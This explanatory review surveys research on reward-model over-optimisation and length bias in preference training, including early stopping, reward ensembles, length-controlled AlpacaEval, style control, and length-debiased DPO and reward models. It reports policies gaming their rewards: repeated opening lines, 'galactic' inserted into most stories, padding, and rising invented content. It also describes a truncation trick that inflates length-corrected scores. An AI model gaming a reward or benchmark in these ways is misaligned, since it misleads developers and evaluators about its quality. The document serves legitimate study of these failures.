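One run trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a thinking judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, that judge's rating of the stories rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. A fall of that size means the gold judge would prefer the earlier stories about 85% of the time. The size of the fall is uncertain, because gold ratings in these runs could change by more than 100 points in ten steps.

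Thinking judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but answer-only judges usually worked better in training. Policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher gold peak in seven of eight matched settings. Their lead averaged 126 points across all eight, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%, although the 95% interval excluded zero in only five. After their peak, they lost an average of 60 points, compared with 130 for policies trained with thinking judges.

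Even among thinking judges, a judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of how good a policy it would train. In a separate test, a judge taken from step 250 of its own training was right 79.2% of the time, yet it trained a better policy than the same judge at step 300, which was right 82.3% of the time. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a judge easier to exploit, since the two kinds of judge were also trained differently.

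Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. In a tournament covering all the main settings, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 with an answer-only judge of the same size and at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Larger policies began to decline sooner under a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of different sizes peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model. The results may be compatible, because a larger policy might cover that distance in fewer steps.

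Raychev and colleagues do not claim that people would prefer the higher-rated stories. The gold judge was trained on votes on human-written stories, and its 79% accuracy on those may not hold for stories by a heavily trained model. LitBench's own reward model had only a small advantage when readers compared AI-written stories. The gold judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only proxies. When the team used a different Qwen3 model to compare the two kinds of policy at their peaks, the answer-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, too small a margin to show which was better.

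A high rating could also hide an obvious fault. At the peak rating of one answer-only run, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. A judge that sees two stories at a time can't penalise this, because both start the same way.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) saw a similar collapse with a score-only reward model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters on LitBench's prompts, using one of LitBench's reward models. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, an outside test graded by AI, peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for.

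Optimising a reward can also worsen qualities that the reward doesn't measure. In *HARPO* (2026), training a small Qwen3 model only on a writing reward raised its score on a creative-writing test from 17% to 43%. On a separate automatic check, the share of outputs with invented information rose from 7% to 24%. Training for creativity first and faithfulness afterwards lowered that share to about 1%, but the writing score reached only 28%.

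### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak in text quality. Developers can't find this peak from the reward, which keeps rising, so they need an outside measure. If that measure is human preference, telling a 70% win rate from a 65% one takes about 670 comparisons for each version of the model, or about 6,700 for ten versions.

A KL penalty has much the same effect as stopping early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting model but didn't change the gold score at a given distance from that model. The team warns that other training settings might give a different result.

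Training can also keep the policy too close to its reference model. When Raychev and colleagues weakened this constraint in DPO by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. In that range, the tighter settings mostly prevented improvement.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

Developers can also have people judge the new policy's texts and retrain the reward model on their choices, so that it covers the kind of text the policy now writes. Stiennon and colleagues did this between the reward model they over-optimised and their final one. They added about 17,600 comparisons, about 12,000 of which included a summary by a policy trained against the earlier reward model.

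Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of training a new reward model for each round of optimisation. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, its gold score should be βd ln k higher than with a single round. In the worked example, four rounds would add about 4.3 to a score of 3.1. This estimate assumes that every round is as productive as the first.

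Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank over the rounds but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains tapered off after three. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest, but it takes more computation each round. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each time was the safest choice, though it discards the previous round's training. Policies that continued from the last round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

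Each round also needs more labelling and another training run. Training Stiennon and colleagues' larger model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days.

Extra comparisons also bring diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%. The KL distance a policy can safely move grows with the logarithm itself, so each doubling of the data increases it by the same small amount.

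They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The rule fitted the results far better than linear or square-root growth in the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. They simulated optimisation by selecting and reweighting existing responses, and have not yet tested the rule with human choices or full training runs.

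### Using several reward models

A text that exploits one reward model's mistake may not get a high score from another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) therefore combines the scores of several models. The most cautious way to combine them is to use the lowest. If three reward models give a story 3, 3 and 9, the average is 5 but the lowest score is 3, so the 9 does not increase the policy's reward.

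This requires every reward model to score every text during training. Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the reward models' weights into a single model, which avoids the extra scoring. Neither approach eliminated over-optimisation in their experiments. If all the reward models were trained on similar comparisons, they may all score the same kind of text too highly, and even the lowest score will then be too high. A developer could instead use a single larger reward model, but that requires a larger pretrained model to start from, which the developer may not have.

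Baldo and colleagues kept one reward model and added penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model checked 32 of the policy's recent texts for recurring flaws that the reward seemed to encourage, and could add one to a list. A smaller model checked every new text against the list and deducted half a point for each flaw it found. With these penalties, the creative-writing score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, compared with 58.9 and 54.8 without them.

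The method requires an extra AI check on all 512 texts in each training step, and it can only penalise habits that the larger model detects. The team also tried retraining the reward model on the habits they had found, but the policy still learned to exploit the new version.

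## Why preference-trained models write longer texts

Preference training usually makes a model's texts longer, because adding words is an easy way to raise the reward model's score. People choose the longer of two texts slightly more often, and reward models tend to exaggerate that preference. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed study of the problem, found that a reward for length alone improved a model's answers about as much as ordinary RLHF did, according to AI judges. The study's tasks were question answering and dialogue, so the results apply more directly to explanatory prose than to fiction.

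### A slight preference for longer text

Singhal and colleagues measured the preference by counting how often the longer text was the preferred one in three public datasets:

- WebGPT records people's choices between answers to open-ended questions. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time.
- Stack takes pairs of answers from a technical forum and counts the one with more upvotes as better. The longer answer won 59.6% of the time.
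- RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both replies, with instructions that made one of them worse. The reply meant to be better was longer 63.1% of the time, though no person chose between them.

Readers also tended to prefer the longer of two summaries or stories. When Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare two summaries by the same model, the labellers chose the longer one 54% to 57% of the time. In LitBench's pairs of Reddit stories, the story with more upvotes was the longer one in 65% of pairs before the team balanced the lengths.

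Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer text can say more. But Wang and colleagues suggest that people also find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which tracked where people looked as they read AI responses, found that they paid most attention to the early part, and spent more of their time there when responses were longer. Someone who skims the rest can see its length without knowing whether it is good.

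The preference for length also depends on what raters are looking for. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model only on judgements of harmlessness, it tended to score longer responses lower, perhaps because a short refusal is often the most harmless reply. Training a policy on that reward model did not increase length.

### How reward models exaggerate the preference

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict people's choices, and length is much easier to detect than a well-chosen example or a clear explanation. The clearest early evidence comes from an editing test by Stiennon and colleagues. When an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

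The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for the shortening edits, 76.2% for people and 66.0% for the reward model. For edits that made the summary longer, people preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time and the reward model 89.2%. The reward model was therefore about as likely as people to prefer improvements that added words, but less likely to prefer those that removed them.

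The same reward model sometimes rewarded repetition. It scored a post's title written twice higher than the title written once 42% of the time. A smaller reward model made that mistake 15% of the time.

In ordinary comparisons, the larger reward model exaggerated labellers' preference for longer summaries only modestly. When both summaries came from the larger supervised model, labellers chose the longer one 56.9% of the time and the reward model chose it 60.3% of the time. The gap was similar for the RLHF model's summaries, but there was no gap for the smaller supervised model's.

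The reward models in *A Long Way to Go* depended much more on length. Among eight answers to the same question, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and also found that scores rose strongly with length.

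To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model usually favoured the longer answer when it agreed with the human choice, and nearly always did when it disagreed. It may therefore have learned much of its scoring from a small set of easy pairs. On WebGPT, it predicted only 61.5% of new human choices correctly, not much better than the 55.7% from always picking the longer answer.

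These correlations don't show whether the reward models gave higher scores for length itself or for the extra information that came with it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to be wordier without changing their content. One short sentence about the benefits of exercise became a long one about "cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification". Reward models and AI judges chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

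The team also tested lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness in the same way. Across all five surface features, including length, people were slightly less likely to choose a text with more of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to (+0.36). The averages don't show how large the disagreement was for length alone. The rewrites weren't perfectly matched either, since the exercise example also gained details, such as a recommended 30 minutes a day.

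### How training turns the preference into longer text

Even a small reward for length can have a large effect on the policy trained with it. Suppose a reward model has learned only that the longer of two answers is preferred 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer answer's reward is then 0.23 higher. With the KL coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the optimal policy would multiply the longer answer's odds by exp(0.23/0.04), or about 300. Real training runs move in the same direction but stop well short of that.

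The team trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on each of the three datasets. The table shows how the length of the models' answers and the reward changed.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens after SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
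| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

After RLHF, the average answer lengths for WebGPT and Stack are close to the test's 256-token limit, so the answers might have been even longer without it.

One WebGPT question is why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model's answer is one sentence about muscle memory. After RLHF, the model's answer starts with a similar reason, then adds a paragraph about discomfort, safety, personal choice, medical conditions and medication. The conclusion, that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort, contradicts the answer's first sentence.

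The fourth row of the table shows the non-length reward gain. To calculate it, the team sorted answers into groups spanning 20 tokens, measured how much the average reward rose in each group, and averaged those rises, giving groups with more answers more weight. Suppose that before training, 80% of a model's answers are short, with a reward of 0, and 20% are long, with a reward of 1. After training, only 20% are short, and each kind of answer scores 0.1 more than before. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. But answers of the same length improved by only 0.1, so the shift to longer answers accounts for the other 0.6.

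On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from length. This estimate is imprecise because few answers after RLHF were as short as those before it, leaving few of similar length to compare. The team repeated the test with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not due to length rose to 15%, but the total gain was only 0.20.

Stack may have done better because its answers were already near the length limit, so the model could gain little reward by writing more. Technical answers may also differ in ways a reward model can detect more easily, such as whether they include code.

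The method counts everything that comes with extra length as an effect of length, including useful information. It also measures changes in the reward model's score, not in what people prefer.

DPO lengthened answers even though it doesn't use PPO, which earlier papers had mostly blamed for the longer texts that RLHF produces. Answers grew from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO's updates encourage longer text when the preferred responses are usually longer. Part of the reason is that DPO adds up the log ratio over every token. If the policy makes each token 1% more likely than the starting model does, the total is about 2 for a 200-token text but only 1 for a 100-token text, so a small change per token widens the gap in favour of the longer text.

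### A reward for length alone

If RLHF's gains came mainly from length, a reward that ignored everything else should work nearly as well. To test this, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

An answer of exactly the target length scores 1, and one of half or one and a half times that length scores 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The team also tried the formula without a KL penalty. In another test, they did no further training and took the longest of eight answers from the SFT model.

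A panel of 12 AI judges built on OpenAI models compared 500 answers from each method with the SFT model's. The table shows each method's win rate, with the average length of its answers in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
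| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the length-only reward and ordinary RLHF are too close to tell apart. The reward models were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, but in this test they did no measurably better than a formula that counts tokens.

The AI judges that gave these verdicts may themselves favour long answers, but a bias towards length can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while training with the length-only reward produced shorter answers, at 118 tokens, that won 56%. The same happened on RLCD. Stack was the only dataset where picking the longest answer did about as well as training.

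Training for length must therefore have changed other features of the text too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive filler is improbable under the SFT model, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy has to reach the target length with more plausible material, such as extra description. That would explain why the gains on WebGPT and RLCD mostly disappeared without the penalty.

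The result is also stronger evidence about weak RLHF than about RLHF in general. Ordinary RLHF won only 58% to 63% of comparisons here, whereas human judges preferred InstructGPT to its SFT version about 73% of the time. In the 2020 summarisation study, which took much more care over its labels, most of the gain over supervised training remained after a correction for length. A length-only reward might not match the results of a better reward model.

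### What the early fixes cost

Singhal and colleagues tried seven ways to limit length. Four changed the reinforcement learning stage:

- a KL coefficient three times as large
- rewards rescaled in each batch to a similar average and spread
- a penalty for length
- leaving long answers out of the updates

The other three changed the data for the reward model:

- removing pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter
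- adding pairs in which an answer to the question beats an answer to a different question
- training only on pairs that an earlier reward model had been unsure about

The table shows the average number of tokens and the win rate against ordinary RLHF, so anything below 50% is a loss. A dash means no reported result, usually because the reward failed to rise during training.

| Model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
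|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, for comparison | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Larger KL coefficient | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Balanced lengths | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Off-topic answers added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Only uncertain pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

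No method worked on all three datasets. Most shortened the answers but lost part of the gain over SFT. With the two most direct methods, penalising long answers and leaving them out, training failed in four of six attempts. This suggests that the policy had few other ways to improve under these reward models.

Two results show that much of the extra length was unnecessary. On WebGPT, rescaled rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 with no reliable loss in win rate. If the judges favoured longer answers, the shorter ones may even have been better. On Stack, the model trained on length-balanced data wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and still beat ordinary RLHF 57% of the time.

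Balancing was less effective elsewhere. On WebGPT it left the reward model's accuracy barely better than chance, at 52.6%. On RLCD it reduced the correlation between length and reward only from 0.67 to 0.62. A reward model can therefore still favor longer answers even when they win no more often than shorter ones in the training data. Later corrections, such as estimating the win rate at equal length, are meant to remove the effect more precisely.

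### Whether longer text is worse

Longer text can be better because it contains more. In the editing test by Stiennon and colleagues, the averages imply that about three-quarters of the edits people made to improve summaries also made them longer. A reward model that learned to associate length with quality in that data was learning a real correlation. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites Hu and colleagues, who argue that longer responses win comparisons mainly because they carry more information.

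A longer response can also give a model room to disagree with the user. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after the team controlled for the model and the post. Agreement needs less explanation than criticism, so penalising length might encourage flattery.

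But extra words can also make mistakes harder to notice. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) asked people whether AI responses were correct. When a response was wrong, they had an estimated 54% chance of noticing if it was medium-length, 25% if it was short, and 31% if it was long. Short responses may give readers too little to check, and long ones may bury the mistake.

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that students showed less understanding, and were more often confused again, after longer replies from an AI tutor. Among replies of the same length, those with more concrete elaboration were followed by better understanding. But the study didn't vary length deliberately, so the longer replies may have gone to students who were already more confused.

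In one WebGPT example, the models are asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. The SFT model chooses paper and plastic cups. The RLHF model correctly chooses iron and aluminium nails, then explains in a paragraph why the other options are wrong. The longer answer is clearly better, but a reader would lose nothing if it stopped after two sentences.

Length is therefore a fault when the added words don't help the reader, and a token count can't show whether they do. Most of this evidence comes from answers and explanations. In fiction, slow description may contribute to the effect, and these studies don't show how much of it readers want.

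### Length in recent models

Reinforcement learning on a reward model can still make a recent model's responses much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's responses on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a reward adjusted for length, the average was nearly unchanged at 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. These results suggest that most of the extra length under ordinary training was avoidable, though the scores came from an AI judge.

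Finished models also tend to write more than a task requires. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) found that models' responses were substantially longer than the target answers for nearly every combination of model and dataset it tested. Borisov and colleagues measured the excess with 304 factual questions, one-line commands and messages too vague to answer, all of which need only a very short response. For "Who wrote 1984?", the minimal answer is "George Orwell", and every character beyond those 13 counts as excess. For each model, they averaged the median excess from the three kinds of prompt.

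GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model from 2023, was the briefest of the 76 models, with an average excess of 23 characters. GPT-4 averaged 51 and GPT-5.2 averaged 87, and the range across all the models was much wider. GPT-3.5 Turbo answers in one word when asked to name the largest planet, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 also give Jupiter's size.

Excess length rose only slightly with release date (correlation 0.21 across 57 models). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.45, so there may be no trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo had also been through preference training, so such training doesn't always make a model wordy on simple questions. The test dates from January 2026 and leaves out the leading models of late 2026. It also doesn't compare models before and after preference training, so it can't show what caused the extra text.

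Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models pairs of correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems. The correct answers came in two versions, one averaging 171 words and a padded one averaging 477. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words. A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct answer equally often with either version.

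An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers were ordinary length, but usually picked the correct answer when only that answer was padded, so it was evidently responding to length rather than the mathematics. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long responses and seem to have overcorrected.

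## Correcting for length in evaluation and in training

In evaluation, researchers correct for length by estimating how often a model would win if its texts were as long as its rival's. In training, they change the reward so that the model gains less by adding words. The evaluation corrections have moved some models many places in the rankings, and one made an AI judge agree more closely with human voters. The training corrections shorten texts, often with little loss in quality as rated by AI judges. But in a 2026 experiment, a length penalty also made a model overconfident and less accurate.

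### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of chat models. A model responds to 805 instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives the probability that the tested model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The test's creators did not correct for length at first, because their data showed that people also tended to prefer longer responses. But once developers competed on the leaderboard, wordier models could gain far more from the judge than they probably would have from people.

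Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done with human choices between summaries:

log-odds that the model wins = model term + length term + prompt term

The model term measures how much stronger the tested model is than the baseline. The prompt term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term is

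φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

where φ is estimated separately for each model. The tanh function flattens out, so extra words matter less and less. A response one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 0.76 × φ, and one two standard deviations longer gets only 0.96 × φ.

To correct the win rate, the team sets the length term to zero and recalculates. Suppose the model term is 0.2, the length term 0.6 and the prompt term zero. The raw log-odds are 0.8, which gives a win rate of 69%. Without the length term they are 0.2, which gives 55%, so most of this model's apparent lead came from length.

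To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows the models' win rates against the baseline's standard responses.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
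| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, but its length-corrected rate by only 10. Claude 2.1's corrected rate still changed by 12 points. Some of the remaining change may be justified, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

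Correcting for length also changed the ranking. An older version of GPT-4, whose responses were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places. One, which used DPO and best-of-16, fell eight places as its win rate went from 34.9% to 30.0%.

Correcting the AI judge's scores for length raised their rank correlation with LMArena's scores from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though chance could still explain the improvement (p = 0.07). LMArena's scores came from human voters, who may also favour longer text. If the improvement is real, the judge probably favoured length more than the voters did.

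Developers can also exploit the correction. Suppose someone cuts most of a model's responses to a few characters and leaves intact only the strong ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression may then attribute the losses to shortness and predict that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's responses, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected figure to 12.2%, with almost no effect on ordinary models.

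### Style control on LMArena

Human votes need a similar correction if the aim is to separate a response's content from its presentation. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the group that then ran LMArena, introduced style control for this purpose. Style control adds the numbers of tokens, headers, bold phrases and lists as features in the site's Bradley–Terry fit.

For each feature, the regression divides the difference between the two responses by their total, then rescales the result so that the features can be compared. An extra 20 tokens therefore counts for much more when both responses are short. Before rescaling, the difference is 20/60, or 0.33, for responses of 20 and 40 tokens, and 20/1,020, or 0.02, for responses of 500 and 520 tokens.

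Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. If one unit is a standard deviation, a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 56% of votes. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long responses tend to contain more lists, so without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists picks up part of the effect of length.

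The next table shows how some models' overall ranks changed with each correction.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models had been tied with much larger ones, and both fell. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, even though length matters more to voters on average. This may be because Claude 3 Opus used much less formatting than its rivals. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, while GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

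The site has since extended the method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added corrections for the number of emojis and for how positive or negative a response sounds. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes corrections for two more biases in votes that the site collects during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the response on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

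In August 2025, Arena left style control off its ranking of search-based answers because style affected those votes differently than it did other votes. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page on a benchmark-tracking site, lists the style-controlled version as the default for the main text ranking in October 2026. Other rankings make similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on human votes that also corrects for how long a response takes to load.

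### When length carries quality

The main objection to these corrections is that a regression can't separate useful length from padding, so it may remove real quality. The same objection applied to the correction for the 2020 summaries. If half of the length term in the worked example reflected useful information, the fair log-odds would be 0.5 and the fair win rate about 62%, between the raw 69% and the corrected 55%.

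LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that a step-by-step explanation could make a response both longer and better. The group planned randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality. Such a trial might show some voters a full response and others a shortened version with the same content.

Defenders can reply that the corrected figure estimates only how the models would compare at equal length. Dubois and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. Their best evidence for it is that asking a model for more detail, which doesn't make it more capable, raised the raw win rates much more than the corrected ones.

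This reply is more convincing for chat than for long writing. The instructions in AlpacaEval are fairly simple, and many don't need a long response. If a user asks for a 3,000-word report, a model that stops after 800 words has failed part of the task, and a correction for length could hide the failure. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting both raw and corrected results, along with the average length of each model's texts.

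### A length term in DPO

Correcting an evaluation doesn't change how a model writes. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore added a length penalty to training. They started from the usual RLHF objective and subtracted α times the number of tokens from the reward. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this new objective gives the loss

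−log σ(Δ + α × (length of preferred text − length of rejected text))

Here σ is the logistic function, and Δ is the usual DPO reward gap, which is β times the difference between the two texts' log ratios. When α is zero, this is ordinary DPO.

The penalty has a plus sign because the added term lets length explain part of the human choice. Suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred text is 50 tokens longer. Before training, Δ is zero, so the extra term of 0.5 gives the preferred text a 62% chance of winning, which leaves the policy less to learn from this pair. If the preferred text is 50 tokens shorter, its chance starts at 38%, and the first update is about 1.6 times as strong. The policy therefore learns more from pairs where people chose the shorter text.

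The team trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data. The preferred texts were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 38 tokens against 35 for summaries and 80 against 76 for dialogue. Yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long on average. With the length term, answers stayed much closer in length to the SFT model's.

GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the datasets. At the same β, adding the length term made no statistically significant difference to the win rate, although GPT-4 tends to favour longer text. A large β also keeps answers short, but it does so by holding the model close to the starting model in every way. Among models whose answers had similar lengths, those trained with a smaller β and the length term had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries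 than those trained with a large β alone.

In training on dialogue, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. With the length term, the win rate kept rising for two passes and ended higher, with answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that a model trained with ordinary DPO quickly learns to write more and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

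They also found that the reward implied by the DPO model had little or no correlation with length on the datasets' own texts, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on texts the trained model had written. A developer who checked only the original comparisons could therefore miss the length bias.

### Reward models that separate length from quality

In standard RLHF, researchers can instead correct for length in the reward model. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and trains their sum to predict people's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. Two more terms in the training loss push the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality score not to. Another term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The policy is then trained on the quality score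 alone.

People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. An ordinary reward model predicted 70.1% of their choices, and the quality score predicted 69.2%. The quality score's rank correlation with length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

The reward model still did much worse when people had preferred the shorter response. In those pairs its accuracy rose from 39.3% to only 45.4%, while it was right in 82.4% of pairs where people had preferred the longer one. This may be because training removes the correlation between reward and length across a whole batch of responses to different prompts, so the reward model can still tend to favour the longer response within a single prompt.

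To compare the trained policies fairly, the team plotted each one's GPT-4 score against its average output length and looked at the best score each method reached at a given length. Above about 210 tokens, policies trained with *ODIN* scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even though the team had used more computing power to tune the ordinary runs and had tried length penalties and limits on the reward.

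### Removing length from a finished reward model

Training a new reward model takes a lot of resources, so in *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues looked for a way to correct an existing one. A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and calculates the score from that list. The team took concise and padded versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaged the representations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the representation space that corresponds to padding.

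If p is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is the representation of a new text, the correction is

corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

The dot product p · h measures how far the text's representation h lies along the padding direction p, and the formula subtracts that component from h. For example, if h is (3, 4) and padding corresponds to the first number, the corrected representation is (0, 4). The reward model then scores the text as usual.

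The method can correct a bias for or against length, which matters because newer reward models often penalise long answers. It reduced the score gap between concise and padded answers, both for models that scored padded answers higher and for models that scored them lower. Removing the length direction slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

On the texts in RewardBench2, the older DeBERTa model's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while that of one newer model rose from 0.27 to 0.31. The newer model had penalised padding in mathematics answers, but it tended to score longer texts higher in this broader set. A reward model's apparent preference for longer or shorter texts can therefore depend on which texts it scores.

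The team also tested the correction in best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval prompts. The average absolute correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five reward models. The team built a new padding direction for this test from other AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so a developer may need new examples for each kind of writing.

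The same approach reduced the reward models' bias against hedged answers. Before the correction, putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.

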